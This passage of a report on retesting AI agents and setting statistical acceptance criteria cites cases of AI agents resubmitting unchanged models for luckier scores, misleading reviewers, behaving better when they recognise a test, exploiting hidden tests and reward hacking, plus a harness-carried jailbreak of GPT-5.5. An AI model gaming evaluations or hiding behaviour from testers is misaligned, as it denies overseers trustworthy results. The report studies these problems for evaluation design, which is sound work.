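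Before training a model, an agent also had to write a short paper describing the method, its data and its settings, without any results. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier and published it unchanged next to the score, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. A monitor checked the description against the code, and the evaluator did not score any code that had changed since it was approved.

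Freezing a method doesn't limit how often an agent can submit it. Of the 1,601 methods in the study, the researchers' checks flagged 39 (2.4%) as cheating. Of these, 26 were unchanged models that the agent resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten of the 39 trained on data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan (some did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a rerun of a method that already worked. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the checks could find, and the researchers say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An evaluator could remove the incentive for reruns by averaging all the scores a model receives.

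The study's check on general ability probably missed some small losses. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The methods passed because each drop was within its margin of error. But if the training had no real effect on this ability, the chance of all ten scores falling would be roughly one in a thousand.

In a later experiment, Petri audits became the tuning measure. Claude Sonnet 5 tuned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 directly on them, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the released model. Because the 65% is the best of many scores on the tuning measure, it is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models. A similar score on an audit that Sonnet 5 had not tuned on would be more convincing.

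### When each fix is the starting point for the next

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop that repeats the whole cycle. In each round, the system uses several automated attack methods to get unsafe answers from the current model and collects the attacks that succeed. It then tries different ways of training on them, first in small trials and later in full. The next round targets the version with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions and don't refuse too many harmless requests.

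The small trials are ranked on a validation set from the same pool of requests as the attacks, so the set is new material from the same source. The winner's gain on it is likely to be too high, because the set is used to choose among the training recipes and because requests from one source often resemble each other. In Chen and colleagues' study, the benchmark used to pick the winner was usually a different dataset.

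*ReSI* took its first requests from the training portion of a collection called WildJailbreak, and Zheng and colleagues class their final results on that collection as in-distribution, meaning that the test resembles the training material. They also tested two attack methods that were absent from the training. For one of these, which uses conversations of several turns, the average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. This result is better evidence than the WildJailbreak results that the protection extends beyond the attacks it was built on, though nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded.

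Repeated rounds create another problem, because the model can lose a little general ability in each one without failing that round's check. Zheng and colleagues guard against this by setting the limits relative to the original model instead of the previous round's winner. The office agent's developers could likewise compare every new version with the first agent, because five fixes that each block 2% more of the authorised messages may look acceptable individually but together block about 10%.

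### When the model recognises the test

A model may be able to tell that it is being evaluated even when the test scenario is new. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If an agent behaves well after a fix only when it recognises a test, it can pass a retest on independent data and continue to send unauthorised messages in deployment.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran into this problem with OpenAI in September 2025, when they trained models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%. On those figures alone, the fix would have passed almost any acceptance criterion. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is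 Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) shows that this awareness itself lowered the rate, because covert behaviour went up when the researchers removed the awareness and down when they added it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising the test, and the drop to 0.4% doesn't show how large that part is.

A control run doesn't solve this. The old and new agents face the same scenarios, but if training has made the new one quicker to notice a test, it may do better for that reason alone. The developers need to measure how often each agent recognises the test as well as how often it fails. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness.

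A newer model can look like a fix for the same reason. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tested two of Anthropic's models on one task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other tempting tasks, but it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. A developer who retested only on the tempting tasks would have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

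Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. It also reports that the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

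The explanation seems to be how the models interpreted the test. Attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when the model guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so treated a warning as something to ignore. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, in which telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective raised the success rate substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially. The experiment matters because the first two figures alone could mean that weaker attempts also produce worse guesses. Test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain.

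*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in an open model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Developers therefore can't correct a retest by subtracting a fixed amount for awareness, because the same scenarios could lead them to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a fix, depending on what the model guesses is being tested.

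### How to tell, and what helps

The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it mentions a test in its reasoning. Hobbhahn reports 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, some of which searched for files with names like "grader.py". But this count misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will systematically overlook such cases, and studies them through the model's internal activity instead.

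Anthropic also has an investigator review each audit transcript using tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. The judge found such influence in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers know that the audit scores are distorted but can't adjust them. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

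*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy: making tests more like real use, keeping information about evaluations out of the training data, and suppressing the awareness itself. Suppression is useful as a check, because if the office agent's failure rate rises sharply when the developers suppress its awareness of being tested, its ordinary score was too good. But suppression treats awareness as a single quantity, which the Qwen results suggest is too simple.

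Starting from real conversations can make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses conversations from a recent deployment, with identifying details removed, to estimate how a new model would behave in the same situations. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may still detect inconsistencies in the simulated replies from its tools, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be recognisable as artificial to the next. A held-out set can therefore lose its value even if nobody has used it, because the supplier has released a more capable model. Whenever the office agent's developers change models, they should check for signs that the new model recognises the set as a test.

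Effort may be better spent on making the task plausible than on adding surface detail. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, open models' awareness of being evaluated depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. For the office agent, that would mean giving the simulated colleague a believable reason to want the message sent before adding signatures and a company logo. The tests covered only one family of scenarios, so this is a suggestion to try out.

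The most direct check is to compare the retest with real use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. OpenAI also reports that when it improved its long-running model on tests built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in production, though it gives no figures. The office agent's developers could release the fixed agent to a few departments, review a random sample of the messages it sends there, and compare the failure rate with the retest's. If the agent fails 0.5% of the time in the retest and 3% in the sales department, the scenarios need replacing, even if nobody has tuned a fix on them.

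## How many fresh runs does a retest need?

The office agent's criterion is 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. The smallest retest that can meet it is 299 fresh runs on 299 independent scenarios, with no failures.

Developers can choose the number of runs by limiting the chance that a bad fix passes the retest. If the agent's true failure rate is p, a single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among fixes that don't meet the criterion, one with a failure rate of exactly 1% is the most likely to pass. To keep its chance of passing to at most 5%, the developers need 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, which means 299 runs. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean runs needed is 3 divided by the failure-rate limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

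### How often a good fix fails the test

A fix with a true failure rate of 0.2% is much better than it has to be, but it will still fail at least once in 299 runs about 45% of the time, and the developers will then reject it. They can reduce the chance of rejecting such a good fix by running more scenarios and allowing a few failures. Under every plan in this table, a fix with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing.

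| Failures allowed | Fresh runs | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 87% |
| 4 | 913 | 52% | 96% |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar plans for testing control policies in a simulated environment, with a looser criterion of 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The plans require 45 runs if no failures are allowed, 77 if one is allowed, 105 if two are and 132 if three are.

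When one failure in 299 runs is enough to fail a small test, developers may still have good reason to think the fix works, and they are often right. They may be tempted to call the failure a fluke, drop the scenario or raise the limit to 2%. A larger test, planned before anyone has seen a result, removes much of that pressure because one failure no longer decides whether the fix passes.

Even with 913 runs, a fix with a 0.5% failure rate passes only about half the time. The closer a fix's failure rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to show whether it is above or below the limit. So before choosing a plan, the developers should decide how good a fix has to be for rejecting it to be a real loss. If they rerun a full set of 1,000 scenarios, they can allow four failures, because five would leave the upper limit above 1%.

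### The price of another attempt

The 5% chance of passing applies to a single test. If the developers bring five fixes to five fresh retests, and each fix has a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance is the same if they submit one such fix to five fresh retests. Drug-testing rules restrict retests for the same reason.

To keep the total near 5%, the developers can give each of the five attempts a 1% chance of false acceptance. Each attempt then needs 459 clean runs, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The required number of runs grows slowly with the number of attempts, but longer tests reject more good fixes. A fix with a failure rate of 0.2% would pass a 459-run test only 40% of the time. For 150 attempts, about as many as Chen and colleagues' agents made on each failure, every attempt would need 797 clean runs, and the same fix would pass about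 20% of the time. Choosing among the candidates on a validation set and running the final test only on the best one takes fewer fresh runs.

### Looking at the results early

With the zero-failure plan, developers who see a failure at run 40 can stop, because the fix can no longer pass. Stopping early to reject the fix doesn't change the verdict, but accepting it early or continuing to test after a disappointing result could.

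Suppose the developers run 299 scenarios, a test that allows no failures, and get one. They extend the test to 473 runs, which allows one failure, and if a second turns up they extend it to 628, which allows two. Each rule on its own has a 5% chance of passing a fix that still fails in 1% of runs. Used one after another on the same growing sample, the three rules pass such a fix about 9% of the time.

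Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, recommend the group sequential test, a method from clinical trials. The developers decide in advance how many times they will look at the results, and apply a stricter standard at each look than they would for a single test. The paper uses the Pocock version, which applies the same standard at every look and keeps the total error at the chosen level. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 percentage points reduced the evaluation needed by 80%. That margin is far too wide for a limit of 1%. The method also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when a test produces only a handful of failures.

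With counts this small, the office agent's developers can calculate the probabilities exactly. They might accept the fix after 370 clean runs, after 555 runs with at most one failure, or after 720 runs with at most two. The total chance of false acceptance is then just under 5%. A fix with a 0.2% failure rate would pass 85% of the time, compared with 87% in the single test of 628 runs, and testing it would take about 510 runs on average. The early looks therefore slightly increase the risk of rejecting a good fix, and the test may need up to 92 more runs than the single test.

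Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets developers check the results after every run. They choose a good failure rate and a bad one, here 0.2% and 1%, and keep a running score of which fits the results better. A clean run moves the score slightly towards the good rate. A failure is five times as likely under the bad rate, and it cancels about 200 clean runs. With the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a fix both near 5%, the test accepts after 366 clean runs, plus about 200 more for each failure. It rejects if failures come too quickly, for example two in the first 36 runs. A fix with a 0.2% failure rate needs roughly 550 runs on average, compared with 913 in a fixed plan with similar error rates, but an individual test has no maximum length.

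*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to a coarser question, whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks or has dropped to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, while Wald's needs about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. The paper gives 34 for an agent that has dropped to 80%, but Wald's standard approximation gives about 53, so the saving in that case is probably smaller than reported.

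Some statisticians deny that early looks need any correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends only on the data and the developers' prior beliefs, so it stays valid whatever made them stop. But that kind of validity doesn't limit how often bad fixes pass. Suppose the developers start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and stop as soon as they are 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. They will accept the fix after 298 clean runs, after 472 runs with one failure, or after 627 with two. Those are almost exactly the three looks that gave a bad fix a 9% chance of passing, and the chance rises if the developers may continue past 627 runs. A company that has promised to limit false acceptances to 5% needs one of the corrected tests.

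Developers may also want to know when they have seen enough kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a new kind. The limit remains valid even if testers check it after every run and stop when they like. The reasoning uses an imaginary gambler who bets that this chance is below, say, 10%. The gambler gains a little from each run that shows nothing new and loses more whenever a new kind appears. As long as the chance is above 10%, the bets are unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. Testers can therefore stop when the gambler reaches that amount and conclude that the chance is below 10%.

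Li and colleagues tried this on records of real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Coding agents fail in far more ways than an office agent that sends mail, but the result suggests that a list of known failures can stay incomplete for a long time.

### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten cases

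All these numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the developers have only 30 new scenarios and run each one ten times. If the agent handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so the 300 runs are not independent.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. At ρ = 0 a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and at ρ = 1 it adds nothing. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. For ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent cases. If all 300 are clean, the developers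 can claim only that the failure rate is below about 5%, not 1%.

Repeating the same scenarios more times would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeats of one item can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between repeats. If ρ is 0.5, each scenario is worth at most two independent observations, so 30 scenarios can't be worth more than 60, however many times the developers run them.

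A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose tasks need reasoning and tools, and of 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from documents. The agents failed these tasks far more than 1% of the time, so the office agent's developers should estimate the correlation from their own repeated runs.

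For measuring an overall rate, running a new task is always at least as good as repeating an old one. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when differences between tasks cause five times as much variance as differences between runs of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

Similar scenarios have the same problem as repeats. If the developers write 299 scenarios in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, the set provides about as much information as 157 independent scenarios. They would need about 570 such scenarios to match 299 independent ones.

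### Failures that a few runs don't reveal

Repeats help identify which scenarios can fail at all. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on two small open models, five times per prompt and then 150 times per prompt in a separate test. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the five-run test and 7.54% in the 150-run test, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had no unsafe answers in the five-run test, 790 produced at least one in the longer test. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63%, while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

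Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate but far too few to identify which prompts were safe. This matters if the developers plan to let the agent act freely in the scenarios it passed and restrict it in the others.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most probable answer, but it complied with 74.0% of the requests at least once over 10,000 random answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

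An LLM judge labelled the answers in both studies, and its errors build up over many repeats. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would report at least one failure in 14% of safe prompts after 150 runs each. That is close to the 16% of clean-looking prompts that later failed for Qwen. The same judge found later failures in only 3.8% of Gemma's clean-looking prompts, so its false alarms can't be that common on every kind of answer. Still, people should read a sample of the hidden failures before anyone relies on the count.

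Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computing, so Broadwater and Broadwater also trained a program on the five-run results to predict where the hidden failures were. The 10% of clean-looking prompts it ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. Picking prompts that resembled known failures worked almost as well. The office agent's developers could do that by hand, using their repeats on scenarios close to the original 59.

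### What a clean benchmark can prove

Safety reports often state that a model gave no harmful answers on some benchmark. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much such a result should change a reader's mind. Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and ratios below 1 favour safety.

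Kaur compares a harm rate p with half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the ratio is [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. If they produce exactly one, it is 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the formulas give these results:

| Risky rate, compared with half of it | Ratio for no harmful answers | Ratio for one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
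| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A reader who thought rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should favour the lower one by about 14 to 1 after a clean result on 520 prompts. For rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result moves the odds only to 1.03 to 1. When the lower rate is half the higher one, as in both examples, a clean result on 520 prompts can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 0.27%. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as the most anyone could feasibly run, that threshold is about 0.0014%.

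The algebra is correct, but one of Kaur's conclusions is misleading. Kaur says that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result outweighs a single observed failure because it carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But a model that fails 1% of the time would have failed about five times, so a single failure is also evidence of safety. Since both results are evidence of safety, neither outweighs the other. A single failure counts against the model, and a clean result counts more strongly in its favour, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

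The ratios also depend on which failure rates Kaur compares. It is hard to distinguish a rate from half that rate. But even if the alternative to 0.1% is a model that never fails, the clean result has a ratio of 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

The formulas assume independent prompts, but real benchmarks contain many variations on the same template. Kaur notes that a correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten prompts would nearly halve the effective number of prompts. AdvBench would then count as about 274 prompts, and the ratio at 1% would be roughly 0.25 instead of 0.07. Kaur considers this adjustment approximate and recommends modeling the dependence directly.

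Comparing two versions of a system usually takes more runs than putting an upper limit on one version's failure rate. Kaur calculates that having an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each version. The office agent's control run needs fewer because the old rate is much higher, at 5.9%. By the same kind of calculation, about 130 independent scenarios per version would be enough to detect a drop to 0.5%, but not to show that the new rate is below 1%.

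### Rare and severe failures

Some failures would be unacceptable even at a rate of one in 100,000. Under the zero-failure rule, it takes about 300,000 clean runs to rule out that rate, so developers need other evidence.

Testers can search for the failure instead of waiting for it. Kaur gives an invented example of a red-team campaign, a planned attempt by skilled testers to make the system fail, which succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that finds nothing provides as much evidence as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts when testing for a failure rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the testers send, because each attempt builds on the last. If a campaign is equally likely to succeed against risky and acceptable models, finding nothing provides no evidence about which kind the model is.

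To use this argument, the developers have to know how often the search finds a failure that exists. A retest makes this easier to estimate, because the unfixed agent has a known failure. If testers who haven't been told which agent they face break the old one in nine campaigns out of ten and never break the new one, the fix has probably removed the failure they were looking for. They may still miss a failure that has moved somewhere else.

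Developers with access to the model's internals can also make the failure more common. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then collect its answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model relative to the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate, and 500 samples are enough for rates around one in 10,000. Each estimate covers only one prompt, and a harmless rewording can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't use this method.

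Replaying real use at large scale can detect rarer failures than a written test set can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI set an advance target of detecting new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of responses. Its predicted rates for known misbehaviours were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but real use produced 35.2, or 21 times as many. OpenAI attributes most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. A larger replay wouldn't correct an error like this, which could turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure.

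No amount of sampling is enough if a single failure could do unlimited damage. Li and colleagues point out that an event too rare to appear in any test can then dominate the expected harm. Developers can instead limit the damage. If the mail server blocks every message from the office agent to more than 20 recipients, an unauthorised message can reach at most 20 people, however rare or common such messages are. The block is ordinary software, so the developers can test it directly by trying to send a message to 21 people from the agent's account.

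## How do acceptance criteria get moved, and what prevents it?

Suppose the office agent's developers test their chosen fix on 1,000 fresh scenarios. The acceptance criterion is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, which allows at most four failures. The agent fails 12 times. The developers have spent two months on this fix, the sales department is waiting for it, and 12 failures are far fewer than the original 59. They have at least seven ways to turn this result into a pass without improving the agent.

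| What moves | What the developers do | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Raise the limit from 1% to 2% | Still 12 failures, but the new limit allows 12 |
| Measure | Count the share of messages that nobody authorised, not the share of scenarios with such a message | 12 in 3,000 messages |
| Scoring rule | Stop counting replies copied to one person too many | 4 failures |
| Runs | Discard eight failed runs in which the calendar server was slow | 4 failures in 992 runs |
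| Scenario mix | Draw a new set in which the agent writes on a colleague's behalf in 10% of scenarios, not 40% | About 3 failures |
| Test set-up | Stop the agent after 20 steps, not 50 | 3 failures |
| Attempts | Repeat the retest on fresh scenarios until the agent passes | 4 failures or fewer, eventually |

In this example, all 12 failures happened when the agent was writing on a colleague's behalf, and nine of them happened after step 20.

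Only the higher threshold changes the claim the company would publish. In the other six cases, the company can still report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and a reader would assume the standard had stayed the same. The staff would receive as many unauthorised messages as before.

Most of these changes can be defended. An extra person on a reply often does no harm, and discarding runs when the test equipment broke down is good practice. But developers who have just seen 12 failures look for excuses in those 12 runs and leave the 988 passes alone. Suppose the calendar server was slow in two-thirds of the failures and two-thirds of the passes. Discarding every slow run would leave 4 failures in about 333, still 1.2%, while discarding only the slow runs that failed would cut the rate to about 0.4%. The passes may also include runs that should be discarded because the server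 crashed before the agent could send anything.

Repeating a retest until the agent passes is slow when people do the work. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.2% has less than a 1% chance of passing any one of these retests, so the developers would probably give up. A program that repeats the retest 100 times has about an even chance of passing at least once. Some of Chen and colleagues' AI agents resubmitted unchanged models to try to get a better score.

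A control run reveals some of these changes. If the developers also run the old agent on the 20-step test, its failures will drop too, which shows that the test has become easier. But a control run doesn't reveal a looser threshold, extra attempts, or runs discarded for only one of the two agents.

### One set of runs, three results

The choice of scoring rule can change a result more than most fixes do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it packed code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected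 answer.

The estimate depended on what METR did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it wasn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

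An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing these results could have presented the same model as fairly ordinary or as more than 20 times better. METR reported the result under its standard rule, then published the alternatives so that readers could see how much depended on the choice. The office agent's developers should likewise write down in advance that a run is a failure if the agent interferes with the test, for instance by deleting a message from the log after sending it.

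Even with a fixed rule, someone still has to find the cheating. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier METR evaluation in which GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. People reviewed the successful runs and found that the model had exploited the test in some of them. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgment.

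### The set-up around the model

An agent's score also depends on its harness, which is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, including the prompts, tools, memory and rules for retrying failed actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important information as the record of the work grows. A larger token budget can raise the score too. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens in such exercises instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

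A poor harness, which makes a model look weak in a test of ability, can make it look safe in a safety retest. An office agent that loses track of its task after 20 steps will send fewer unauthorised messages, but it will also send fewer authorised ones, which is another reason to measure both.

The same problem arises when testers attack a safeguard. The Institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness for attacking GPT-5.5. The harness inserted a reusable trick for getting past the safeguards and carried it from one turn of the conversation to the next. The experts found a jailbreak that drew out forbidden material for every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. If developers found such a hole with a custom harness and then retested the fix with single typed prompts, a good result would show very little about whether the fix worked.

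OpenAI recommends that comparisons between systems keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a harness chosen before the test. Sometimes the harness still has to change. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. The office agent's developers can likewise run the old agent in the new harness.

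### Criteria that loosen after each success

So far the developers have moved the criterion because a fix failed, but criteria can also loosen when things go well. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, describes how NASA had come to accept warning signs.

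The acceptance criterion for the rubber rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rocket joints moved, in practice, from no erosion to no more erosion than the shuttle had already survived. The design did not allow for any erosion, but hot gas had eroded some rings on earlier flights, once to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is a margin above the load a part must carry without damage. If a bridge should carry a certain load undamaged, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor.

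Feynman found another example in the main engines. NASA had borrowed a rule from civil aviation that let it certify an engine for a given running time if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failure. Aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After cracks had appeared in many blades, NASA counted only a broken blade, and by that definition no engine had failed. The argument for the change was that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, and Feynman allowed that this might be correct. But the requirement to run twice as long without failure meant much less under the new definition.

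The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th mission, and 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. Feynman reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

The office agent's criterion could loosen in the same way. The company releases a version with a failure rate of 1.3% as a temporary exception, and nobody complains for three months. At the next retest, a manager argues that the staff have been happy with 1.3%, so 1.5% can't be a serious problem. But the staff may not have noticed the unauthorised messages, or the messages may have been harmless by luck.

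### How drug laboratories handle a failed test

Drug makers test a batch before they sell it, and rejecting a batch is expensive, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has detailed advice on what a laboratory should do after a failed test. Its *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) warns against "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until the batch passes and then disregarding the failures without scientific justification. FDA inspectors have found firms doing this. The document covers chemical tests, and much of it is advisory, though it draws on binding regulations.

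After a failed result, the laboratory first looks for a mistake of its own. A supervisor goes over the method with the analyst, checks the calculations and instruments, and if possible examines the original solutions before anyone discards them. If the laboratory finds clear evidence of a mistake, it invalidates the result and tests again, but keeps the original data with an explanation. Otherwise, the firm's quality unit, which approves or rejects batches, leads a wider investigation that includes production.

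That investigation may include retests of the original sample. The firm should set the maximum number of retests in writing beforehand and not change it in response to the results. The FDA also says it is often important for a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do some of the retests. After the planned retests, the firm evaluates the batch. If the results are still unsatisfactory, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

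If the first test fails and nobody finds an error in it, the FDA sees no scientific basis for discarding that result in favour of later passes. The firm should report every result and consider them all when deciding whether to release the batch.

By this standard, the office agent's developers could discard the eight runs only if they showed that the slow calendar server had made those runs invalid. Servers are also slow in real offices, so if the agent got no reply from the calendar, assumed that it had permission and sent the message, the run is valid and the agent failed.

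The FDA also advises analysts not to continue a test that they already expect to invalidate because of an obvious error. An analyst who continued could see the result before deciding whether the error mattered. For the same reason, the developers should identify broken runs before the judge labels them, using a rule that applies equally to passes and failures.

### Averages that hide a failure

The FDA gives two examples of how an average can mislead. In both, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount of its active ingredient.

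| First test | Retests | Average | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90% and 91% | 90% | The retests tend to confirm the low first result |
| 80% | 85% and 105% | 90% | The results vary so much that they may not be reliable |

Both averages barely meet the specification, but neither set of results is reassuring. The FDA wants the quality unit to judge the batch by the individual results. It accepts averaging when the written method calls for it, for example when an instrument measures the same preparation two or three times to produce one result. But a firm shouldn't start averaging after a failure if it didn't average in the original test.

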